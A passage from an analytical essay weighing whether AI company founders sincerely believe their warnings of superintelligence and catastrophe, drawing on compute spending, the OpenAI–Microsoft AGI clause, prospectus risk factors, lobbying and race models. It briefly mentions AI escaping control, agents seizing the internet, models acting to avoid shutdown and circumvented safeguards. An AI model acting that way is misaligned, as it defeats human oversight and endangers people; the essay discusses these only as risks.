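Founders also have to prepare for a future in which AI progress stalls. Popst points out that a company that neglected its revenue could then lose to Google, whereas if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to care about the neglect. He thinks a couple of hundred engineers, paid partly in shares, could add adverts and health features to ChatGPT.

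Even at $1 million each, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, or 0.5% of the $40 billion that Popst says OpenAI raised in 2025. Suppose Altman were 90% sure of takeoff, and thought that a company without these products would lose $10 billion if takeoff didn't happen. The expected loss from not building them would be $1 billion, five times the annual cost of the engineers. He should therefore build the products even if he thinks they will probably be pointless.

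Popst adds that superintelligence could arrive and still make its builders little money, because competitors would soon offer something nearly as good. He puts Chinese models about six months behind, and expects that in 2028 he will probably use an older open model instead of paying for the best. He also doubts he would have a use for a model that could complete tasks 10,000 times longer than today's models can. One reader replied that such a model would amount to the singularity, so it made no sense to think its owner would struggle to find customers. The reader seems right about a model that capable, but in the years before one exists, a price war could ruin a company that had correctly predicted the technology.

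The insurance argument works less well for products that use a lot of computing power. Popst's list includes Sora, OpenAI's app for making short videos, and the craze for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of Studio Ghibli. These use computers that could be training the next model, which matters more than the engineers' pay. They did bring in users and publicity. But computing power is a founder's scarcest resource, and the closer he thinks takeoff is, the less he should want to use it for entertainment. That makes these products harder for a believer to explain than the adverts.

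### How much computing power should a believer buy?

Someone who is more confident of takeoff than bond investors are has an obvious opportunity to borrow at today's rates and buy every computer available. Patel put this to Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within a few years, yet he had recently stressed that Anthropic was buying computing power more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought this caution made more sense for someone who expected much slower progress.

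Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but less sure how soon it would bring in money. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order the computers needed for $1 trillion of revenue long before it knew whether the revenue would come. It would be committing to spend about $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if the growth it forecast came just a year late.

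A simple example shows how much a founder's confidence should matter. Suppose a company has $100 billion in total and must decide today how much to commit to extra computers for 2028. If powerful AI brings in revenue on time, the company doubles what it committed. If the revenue is late, it loses what it committed.

A company that cared only about its average profit would commit everything whether its credence was 70% or 90%. At 70% each dollar earns 40 cents on average (0.7 − 0.3), and at 90% it earns 80 cents. But the company would also have a 30% or a 10% chance of losing everything. A company that wants to be around for the next decision can use the Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling theory that makes a gambler's money grow fastest over a long series of bets:

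**share to commit = p − (1 − p) ÷ b**

Here p is the credence that revenue will come on time, and b is the profit on each dollar if it does.

| Credence | Commitment if each dollar earns $1 | Left if revenue is late | Commitment if each dollar earns $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $40 billion | $60 billion | $67 billion |
| 90% | $80 billion | $20 billion | $89 billion |

Under the rule, founders never commit a larger share of their money than their credence, however large the prize. A founder who is 70% sure should always hold back at least $30 billion, so holding money back isn't a sign of disbelief. Amodei told Patel that his hunch of one to two years, or perhaps one to three, was "more like a 50/50 thing", though he was at least 95% sure of powerful AI within ten years. At 50%, a founder should commit nothing if each dollar earns one dollar, and $45 billion if each dollar earns ten.

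Zuckerberg weighs the risks differently. In a September 2025 podcast interview, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence. The Kelly calculation omits that second risk because it assumes a company that buys nothing is no worse off than before. A founder who thinks the runner-up gets nothing should buy more than the table suggests. Meta could also survive a mistake that would ruin Anthropic, since its advertising revenue would still cover its bills. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest technology companies were committing, but that gap may reflect how much money each company has more than how strongly its leaders believe in takeoff.

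Patel objected that if he had a real country of geniuses, he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run it. The geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI if established companies were slow to hire them. He said Amodei's position was compatible with thinking that trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. "That's just not my view," Amodei replied, and predicted that the industry would be earning trillions before 2030.

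Amodei also argued that the industry as a whole is buying computing power at about the rate his forecast implies. He estimated that it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this figure was tripling each year, which would bring it to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to 15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He added that a company gains much less from its second $500 billion of computers than from its first. Patel answered that the extra computers would matter a great deal if a competitor was buying them.

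Amodei's explanation is convincing for customers outside the company. Even if an AI could invent a cure for every disease, the cures would have to wait for trials and factories, and he pointed out that polio survives decades after the vaccine. The explanation is less convincing for AI research, because an AI company can use its own AI there without waiting for customers or regulators. Anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development sharply should put a very high value on computers for that research. So Amodei's purchases fit a belief that powerful AI is close and will take some years to pay for itself. They fit less well with a belief in an explosive takeoff, in which a company's lead over its rivals in 2027 decides the outcome.

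### The company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence has behaved much as critics say a believer would. Komo's *What is Safe Superintelligence?* quotes the company's description of itself as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". It had no revenue in February 2025, when Fortune reported that it was raising more than $1 billion. It later raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. Its valuation had been $5 billion in September 2024.

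So some investors will pay for superintelligence alone, and Popst's claim that founders can't sell it to them is too strong. But Komo's *How much has Safe Superintelligence raised?* puts the company's disclosed funding at about $3 billion, less than a tenth of what Popst says OpenAI raised in 2025. Nobody has yet raised $100 billion just by promising superintelligence.

Sutskever doesn't accept that he needs that much. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that SSI's money goes further than it seems because its rivals spend so much of their computing power on serving customers. If he is right, the first defence of the adverts is weaker than it looks, since the products use up much of the money they are supposed to raise. But SSI has yet to show that a company can reach the frontier this way.

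SSI's plan has also become less firm. Daniel Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025 and Sutskever took over. In the November interview, Sutskever said that the company might release something before superintelligence, partly because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work and partly because the wait might be long. The second reason gives the critics some support, because it implies that a company sells products when superintelligence is further off.

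But his example also shows that a company's products are an unreliable guide to its founder's timeline. Sutskever has one of the slowest forecasts among the founders, yet his company sells nothing, while Altman, who says takeoff has begun, sells adverts. SSI avoided products mainly to protect its safety work from commercial pressure, so this is better evidence that Sutskever thinks AI is dangerous than that he thinks it is near.

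### Contracts that mention AGI

OpenAI used to tell its investors in writing to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that the warning was still on OpenAI's website while the company was trying to become more conventionally profit-seeking. OpenAI gave up little by issuing the warning. Its limit on investors' profits was stronger evidence of what it believed, because a limit that high would matter only if the company became extremely profitable. Altman abandoned the limit in 2025, writing that it had suited a world with one dominant AGI company and made less sense in a world with many.

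The warning also suggests a reason for employees to sell their shares. If money may not matter after AGI, they need savings mainly in case AGI doesn't arrive, and in that case OpenAI's shares would probably be worth much less. An employee who thinks takeoff is 70% likely can therefore sensibly sell some shares and buy a house. But an employee who expects wealth to matter more than ever after takeoff should keep as many shares as possible.

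The most revealing contract is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which would have no commercial rights to AGI itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions. In 2023 the two companies agreed that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

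The $100 billion definition of AGI is best understood as protection for Microsoft's investment, though critics have mocked it as proof that OpenAI thinks of AGI as a sum of money. Microsoft had spent billions of dollars on OpenAI and didn't want to lose its rights because of an announcement, so it insisted on a test based on profits. The definition shows how little Microsoft trusted OpenAI to judge for itself whether it had reached AGI, but it is very little evidence of when either company expected that to happen.

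The clause effectively ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI will keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Quartz (2026) reported that the rate remains 20%, with a new cap on the total. On its face, this was a poor deal for a believer. OpenAI gave up an exit that would open when AGI arrived, which would be very valuable to someone who expects AGI in two years but almost worthless to someone who expects it in thirty.

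But in return OpenAI got a cap on its payments to Microsoft, which a believer would also value. Without a cap, it would owe Microsoft $200 billion a year on annual revenue of $1 trillion. The faster OpenAI expects its revenue to grow, the more a cap is worth. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* also says the company can now sell its products through any cloud provider, which would help it whether or not takeoff was coming. We can therefore infer little from the payment terms about what Altman expects.

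The licence is harder to explain. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and the announced terms no longer make an exception for AGI. If superintelligence arrives before then, as Altman's public statements suggest it will, OpenAI has already agreed to share it with one of the largest companies in the world. Altman may not have had much choice, since OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure in 2025 and to sell through other clouds in 2026. OpenAI also guarded its research methods more closely than its models. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to those methods were to end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 at the latest. That precaution makes sense for a company that expects its methods to become very valuable soon. Even so, a founder who was confident of superintelligence by 2032 should have fought hard to keep it out of the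 licence. OpenAI signed without that exception, which is stronger evidence than its adverts that Altman doesn't believe what he says.

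## Do warnings of catastrophe help these companies?

A warning about extinction commits a company to nothing, unlike OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, which binds OpenAI until 2032. Critics go further and say the warnings bring in money. If so, the warnings are poor evidence of belief, because a founder who didn't believe them would have the same reason to give them. If the warnings instead lose these companies money or limit their freedom, a founder who didn't believe them would have done better to keep quiet.

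### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it brings the speaker no direct penalty, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a person who knows a fact and sends a message about it to someone else, who then decides what to do. Crawford and Sobel found that such messages can still carry information, but how much depends on how closely the two people's interests match.

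Suppose a founder knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a government, which thinks every value equally likely, wants its response to match the danger. The founder wants a response 0.1 above the danger, perhaps because alarm is good for business. The government can't trust an exact figure, because the founder would inflate it. But it can trust the founder to say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it hears "below", it responds at 0.15, the middle of that range, and if it hears "above", it responds at 0.65. A founder who knows the danger is 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Founders who know of less danger therefore prefer to say "below", and those who know of more prefer "above". If the founder wanted a response 0.25 or more above the danger, the government could learn nothing from any message.

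We should discount AI companies' warnings if alarm helps them. If they would profit more from calm, their warnings deserve extra weight because the companies are speaking against their own interests.

Costly signals are a way around the problem. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who can't tell which applicants are able. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $200,000. It costs an able student $100,000 in fees and effort, and a less able student, who finds the work much harder, $300,000. Only able students will take the degree, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if it teaches nothing useful. The degree works as a signal because it would cost less able students more than they would gain, and it wouldn't separate the two groups if it were equally expensive for both.

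Supporting a safety law that costs the company $1 billion may be worthwhile for a founder who thinks the law could prevent a catastrophe, but a founder who expects no catastrophe would only lose by supporting it, unless the law benefits the company in some other way.

A warning with a deadline puts much more of a founder's reputation at risk than an undated warning of extinction. Ortutay reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that in six to twelve months AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet. If AI can't do this by September 2027, his critics will be able to hold the warning against him, although "could" leaves him some room to defend it.

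### Danger as advertising

The most familiar accusation is that AI companies warn of danger to advertise how powerful their products are. As Alexander summarises it, customers are meant to conclude that a product clever enough to wipe out humanity can certainly handle their office work. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, was blunter in a post quoted in *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger* (Mark, 2026). He wrote that "IPOs need hype & puffery", and he thought that calling your own product dangerously awesome was both.

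Richard Seymour made a more careful version of the case in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), which revives Vinsel's term "criti-hype". Seymour argues that the warnings exploit two meanings of the word "goal". Researchers can observe that a model regularly produces certain outputs and may find it convenient to call this a goal. The frightening scenarios require a goal in a stronger sense, an inner aim that causes the model to acquire further aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Seymour thinks language models, like thermostats, have no such inner aim.

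This objection is weaker than it looks, because a program that reliably acts to avoid being switched off is a problem whether or not it wants anything. It also has little bearing on sincerity. Seymour doesn't doubt the sincerity of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, or of Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Coxon expected his warning to be called marketing, and wrote in his resignation note, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted by Duncan, 2026, in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). But an advertisement can work just as well when the person delivering it is sincere.

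Whether it works depends on the audience. Two days after Coxon resigned, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several investors and analysts about the warnings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought they were good for sales, because if AI is a serious threat, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," he said, referring to the meetings at which a company pitches its shares to investors.

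Singh's mechanism fits some dangers much better than others. A bank that fears hackers who use AI may well buy AI to find its own weaknesses first, but fear that a superintelligence will escape human control gives it no obvious reason to buy a subscription from the company building it. A company whose warnings were purely commercial would therefore emphasize cyberattacks and leave out extinction.

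Other people Peck interviewed saw less benefit. Asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, S&P analyst Naveen Sarma said "No," and added that the question doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions were "all over the map", and that some investors feared talk of catastrophe would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting their own. Mark Malek of Siebert worried much more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the security firm CrowdStrike's market value.

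If Sarma is typical, investors neither reward nor punish warnings of extinction, which makes the warnings close to true cheap talk. Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen during the September warnings. This counts against the idea that the executives were trying to push share prices up, but it doesn't settle the matter, because other news also affects prices over a few days.

Kedrosky's point about the White House supports Alexander, who says that if these corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". A company that only wanted to look powerful could impress customers by publishing its models' test results, without suggesting that the government should take control of it. Anthropic seems to consider nationalisation a real possibility, since its prospectus, according to Nolan, covers it alongside the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

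The marketing theory fits Anthropic best because, as Ortutay observes, Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety. A customer who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to prefer the supplier that worries most about the danger. OpenAI benefits less from this fear because people who are frightened of AI don't usually think of OpenAI as the cautious choice.

### Executives who play it down

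Most heads of the largest technology companies have dismissed the danger of extinction from AI or avoided the subject. We would expect more executives to warn of it if doing so were good for business. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, is a partial exception, since he said in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

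Zuckerberg also seems to have thought that warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone his warnings down. He worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were about to harm the world.

A defender of the marketing theory can answer that Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have other things to sell, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have only AI and need investors to think it will change everything. That answer works less well for Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. If fear raised total spending on AI, Nvidia would benefit whichever company issued the warnings. Yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the technology to a microwave oven in 2023. In September 2026 he told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).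 By then Amodei was calling for a slowdown, which would cut sales of chips, so Huang also had a financial interest in dismissing the danger. The microwave comparison is better evidence because he made it when nobody was close to slowing AI development.

Altman's record also counts against the theory. In 2015, before OpenAI was founded, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of an online supplement to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, contrasts this with his testimony to Congress in May 2023, where he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy as concerns, but not extinction. He did suggest testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

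After that his tone softened. "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," he said in November 2023. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he specified only one downside, upheaval in the job market. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. It raised far more in 2025, the year he described the singularity as manageable.

When Altman was raising more money than ever, he was also warning less than ever, so he presumably didn't think investors wanted warnings. OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, after he had put off a stock market listing. But this record also hurts his credibility, because someone who plays down a danger while courting investors is fitting his words to his audience, and we can't be sure that he stopped doing so when he became alarmed again. Amodei, by contrast, published his essays on pacing the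 frontier in the months around Anthropic's listing, when attention would have been most useful for marketing but also most risky legally.

### What the prospectus is worth as evidence

Anthropic also included its warnings of catastrophe in its October 2026 prospectus, for people who were about to buy its shares. The prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, but most of the risks are more ordinary, such as losing key staff, depending on a few large customers and running short of computing power.

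The filing's passage about the risk to humanity is more careful than headlines suggested. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it at length. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", then says that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers failed to take appropriate safeguards. Anthropic reports these concerns without endorsing them or giving odds. Nolan found a more striking passage, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

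Much of this is due to US law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, requires a company to describe the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. "Material" roughly means important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. To discourage long risk sections, the SEC has since 2020 required any company whose section exceeds 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages, but this has done little to shorten them.

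Lawyers write at such length because of section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets people who bought the shares sue if the filing misstated a material fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even if its mistake was honest. If a company sold shares at $100 and they were worth $40 when investors sued over an accident it should have warned about, it could owe up to $60 a share.

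Leaving out a necessary warning could cost a company billions of dollars, but the law has no comparable penalty for warning about something that never happens, and an extra page costs almost nothing. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about an optimistic forecast if the same document gave specific warnings about what might go wrong, which lawyers call the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so the warnings matter even more to a company going public.

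Vague warnings give less protection, and a company can get into trouble for describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. This probably explains some of the filing's frankest language. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". That sounds like a confession, but a careful lawyer would also write it about safeguards that people have already got round.

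Amodei's earlier statements left the lawyers little choice in any case. He had publicly given a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe. If the filing had said nothing about it and an accident had then sunk the shares, investors' lawyers would have quoted him on the first page of their complaint. (If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the warning mainly protects the company from lesser disasters.)

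Suppose a company whose leaders feared AI would include such a passage 99% of the time, and a company whose leaders didn't, but who had said the same things in public, would include it 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the leaders feared AI would raise that to 51%. The passage does carry some risk for Anthropic, because someone injured by Claude could use it to show that the company knew of the danger. But that person could already find plenty of similar statements in Amodei's essays and interviews.

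SpaceX's shorter section is no better evidence that Musk's warnings are insincere. SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, so an AI accident threatens a smaller share of what its investors are buying.

### Changing the subject

Another accusation is that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so a story about the end of the world may displace one about plagiarism or water use. Lennard found the timing of the September warnings suspicious, because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She argued that the talk is convenient for the executives whether or not they were lying. She didn't claim to know if they were, and thought it a waste of time to speculate.

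The September wave is a poor example of a planned distraction, since it began when Coxon resigned and accused his employer of gambling with people's lives. Altman, Amodei and Musk joined in afterwards, so none of them chose the timing, though they may still have seen an opportunity.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also tested how such warnings affect readers, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments can't show whether these warnings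 change what newspapers cover or what legislatures debate, but they do suggest that a company couldn't use fear of catastrophe to distract the public from problems such as data centres.

### Rules that rivals can't afford

The accusation of regulatory capture is more serious. Capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that hurt smaller competitors. If complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20% for a company with $50 million. The large company might therefore want the law even if it didn't believe in the danger.

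In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting this. Two years later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Steve Eisman, another investor who bet against the housing market, described the supposed plan most clearly, in remarks that Markus quoted on Substack in September 2026. He thinks the labs have realised they have no lasting advantage over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He says they are therefore "trying to manufacture a crisis" that will lead to regulation, which they can shape to give themselves a duopoly.

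People often cite Huang and Burry in support of this theory, but they said different things. Huang told CBS that the doomsayers "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then added that he didn't know what their motives were. His guess was almost the opposite of Eisman's. He claimed that the labs weren't really asking for more laws and that "they're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Burry wrote that "slowing benefits incumbents", meaning slower development, and suspected the companies of preparing an excuse for growth that was slowing anyway.

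Burry's claim is true only if everyone slows down, because a leading company that slows down alone loses its lead. It keeps its lead if it persuades the government to slow everyone down. Amodei has asked for common standards, independent evaluators and international cooperation. These requests are consistent with wanting to keep Anthropic's lead, but also with wanting to avoid a catastrophe, because a slowdown that a rival could ignore wouldn't prevent one.

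Eisman's theory doesn't fit well with the details of actual laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely spares the small companies it should crush under his theory. The open-weight models that worry Eisman come largely from China, where a California law has little force. A company that wanted protection from them would do better to campaign for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic does campaign for those limits, and that campaign would be a more promising place to look for capture than its support for safety reports.

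Whether safety rules keep out competitors depends partly on what they cost. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases Alexander as estimating that they would add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. The essay objects that this holds only if a company can keep safety work separate from everything else, since hiring evaluators and waiting for their results also slows down everyone around them. If Alexander is right, the rules would cost too little to keep many competitors out, but a founder's support for them would also be weaker evidence of what the founder believes, because it would cost the company little.

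### What the companies have lobbied for

Opposing a cheap safety rule reveals more about a founder's beliefs than supporting one. Suppose a law adds $200 million, or 2%, to the cost of a $10 billion training run and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $250 each. A founder who takes the danger seriously should oppose the law only if he thinks it would do almost no good, or would do harm.

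OpenAI's record looks poor by this standard. In the same testimony of May 2023, Altman asked Congress for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue them over a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, which is a respectable position, but no federal law was on its way. A year later OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, a milder bill.

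This is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture, because OpenAI kept rejecting the safety rules that, on that theory, it wanted as protection from competitors. (Eisman could reply that OpenAI was holding out for rules it could write itself.) OpenAI's behaviour is equally hard to reconcile with a strong belief in the danger. It acted much like an ordinary company that wants regulators to leave it alone.

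Musk said in 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, though it would have covered xAI. His support is some evidence that he believes his warnings, but xAI was then well behind OpenAI, and a law that slowed the leaders would have helped it. Google's opposition to the bill is weak evidence of what Hassabis believes, because he doesn't run Google's lobbying.

Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals have. It asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 outright. That law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so it had to change little to comply.

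The political damage may have been greater. In October 2026 Amodei answered criticism from the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that supporting SB 53 had been "politically perilous" when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Sacks's attack came within weeks of the law's signing, so the danger was real. A founder who cared only about profit would have had good reason to avoid antagonising the White House.

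The industry's political funds divide along similar lines. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill. Meta has set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic said that month that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so it could easily afford the gift, which was about 0.14% of a year's revenue. Brockman's support for Leading the Future is harder to reconcile with the essay on keeping people in control that he and Altman published in November 2026. He may have changed his mind in between, but he had already helped pay for a campaign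 against some of the few people trying to pass safety laws.

Anthropic's record became more complicated in the autumn of 2026, when a bill it had drafted for Congress leaked. Mowshowitz described the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin complained that some of the language seemed intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI systems, and that the federal government would have had to meet an extremely high standard to block one itself. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

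The leak gives Huang's suspicion more support than Eisman's. The parts of the draft that Calvin objected to would have freed both Anthropic and its competitors from state laws, and would not have helped create a duopoly. The draft also contained new federal duties, which a company that wanted only relief from state laws had no reason to include. Still, a founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more should want governments to be able to stop any dangerous model easily, including his own company's.

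Amodei has one good reason to want limits on the federal government's power. In February 2026 Donald Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, though in September an appeals court panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk. Someone in Amodei's position could sincerely fear AI and also fear giving Trump an easy way to shut the company down. That would explain why he wants it to be hard for the White House to block a model, but it doesn't explain why California should lose the power to block a dangerous one.

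## Can competition explain why people who fear AI keep building it?

A founder who thinks AI might kill everyone can lobby for safety laws, but he can also stop building it. Founders who give the warning usually reply that stopping would only hand the lead to someone less careful. If they are right, shutting the company down, as Baker recommends, would make a catastrophe more likely, and their refusal to do it is weak evidence of what they believe. But their reply also implies something about how a frightened founder should treat his rivals, and we can compare that with what the founders have done.

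### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies are building superintelligence, and each must choose between working carefully and hurrying. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting there first. If only one hurries, it has a 90% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both are careful, 20% if one hurries and 30% if both do. Each founder values his own safe victory at 100, a safe victory by the rival at 60, and a catastrophe at nothing. If both are careful, each can expect 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60), which is 72. The same sum gives the other results:

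| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **You are careful** | You 72, rival 72 | You 51, rival 77 |
| **You hurry** | You 77, rival 51 | You 56, rival 56 |

You do better by hurrying whether your rival hurries (56 rather than 51) or not (77 rather than 72). So both companies hurry and get 56, although both would have preferred the 72 they would get if neither hurried. In a prisoner's dilemma like this one, two people can sincerely fear the technology and still race each other to build it.

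The result depends heavily on the figure of 60, though. A founder who values the rival's safe victory at 90 should be careful whatever the rival does (he gets about 86 instead of 79 if the rival is careful, and 73 instead of 67 if not). The switch from racing to being careful comes when he values that victory at about 73. Fear of AI therefore isn't enough to make a founder race, because he must also think it matters a great deal who wins. This fits Herbst's (2026) argument in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the companies race because they fear each other, and that their newer fear of the technology hasn't displaced the older one.

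A founder who sees no danger will also race. With the risk of catastrophe set to zero, he gets 80 points whether both companies are careful or both hurry, but he still does better by hurrying whatever the rival does. Racing is therefore poor evidence of whether a founder fears AI. Wanting an enforceable agreement to be careful is better evidence, because the agreement would be worth 16 points to the frightened founder and nothing to the other, who would resent even a small burden. The exception is a company that has fallen behind, which will want the leaders to slow down whether or not it fears AI.

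### More rivals, and better-informed ones

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals its level of precaution, and if the AI isn't safe, everyone loses everything. Teams also have a level of enmity, from 0 (they don't mind a rival's safe victory) to 1 (they mind it as much as a disaster). The model assumes that the first AI settles the future, that each team chooses once, and that teams can't make agreements.

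If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each one chooses:

**precautions = μ ÷ (n × e)**

up to the maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity and μ is the greatest skill a team could have, which also reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team's precautions only matter if it wins, and with more rivals it expects to win less often, so it gives up less by cutting them. Halving the enmity brings the figure for five teams down to 60%.

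Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by what happens when teams learn about each other. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everybody knows everybody's. A leader who knows the rival is far behind can afford to be careful, but a leader who knows the race is close will drop nearly every precaution. (With less enmity, the last two figures can change places.)

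AI companies now know a good deal about each other. They can test a rival's system as soon as it is on sale, and sometimes they learn about its internal work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Publishing that finding made Anthropic more open, but it also showed OpenAI and Google how fast they would have to go to keep up. The model rules out agreements, so it can't be used to judge whether such openness does more harm than good. Rivals who agreed to slow down would need to see each other's progress to know whether anyone was cheating.

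### Better us than them

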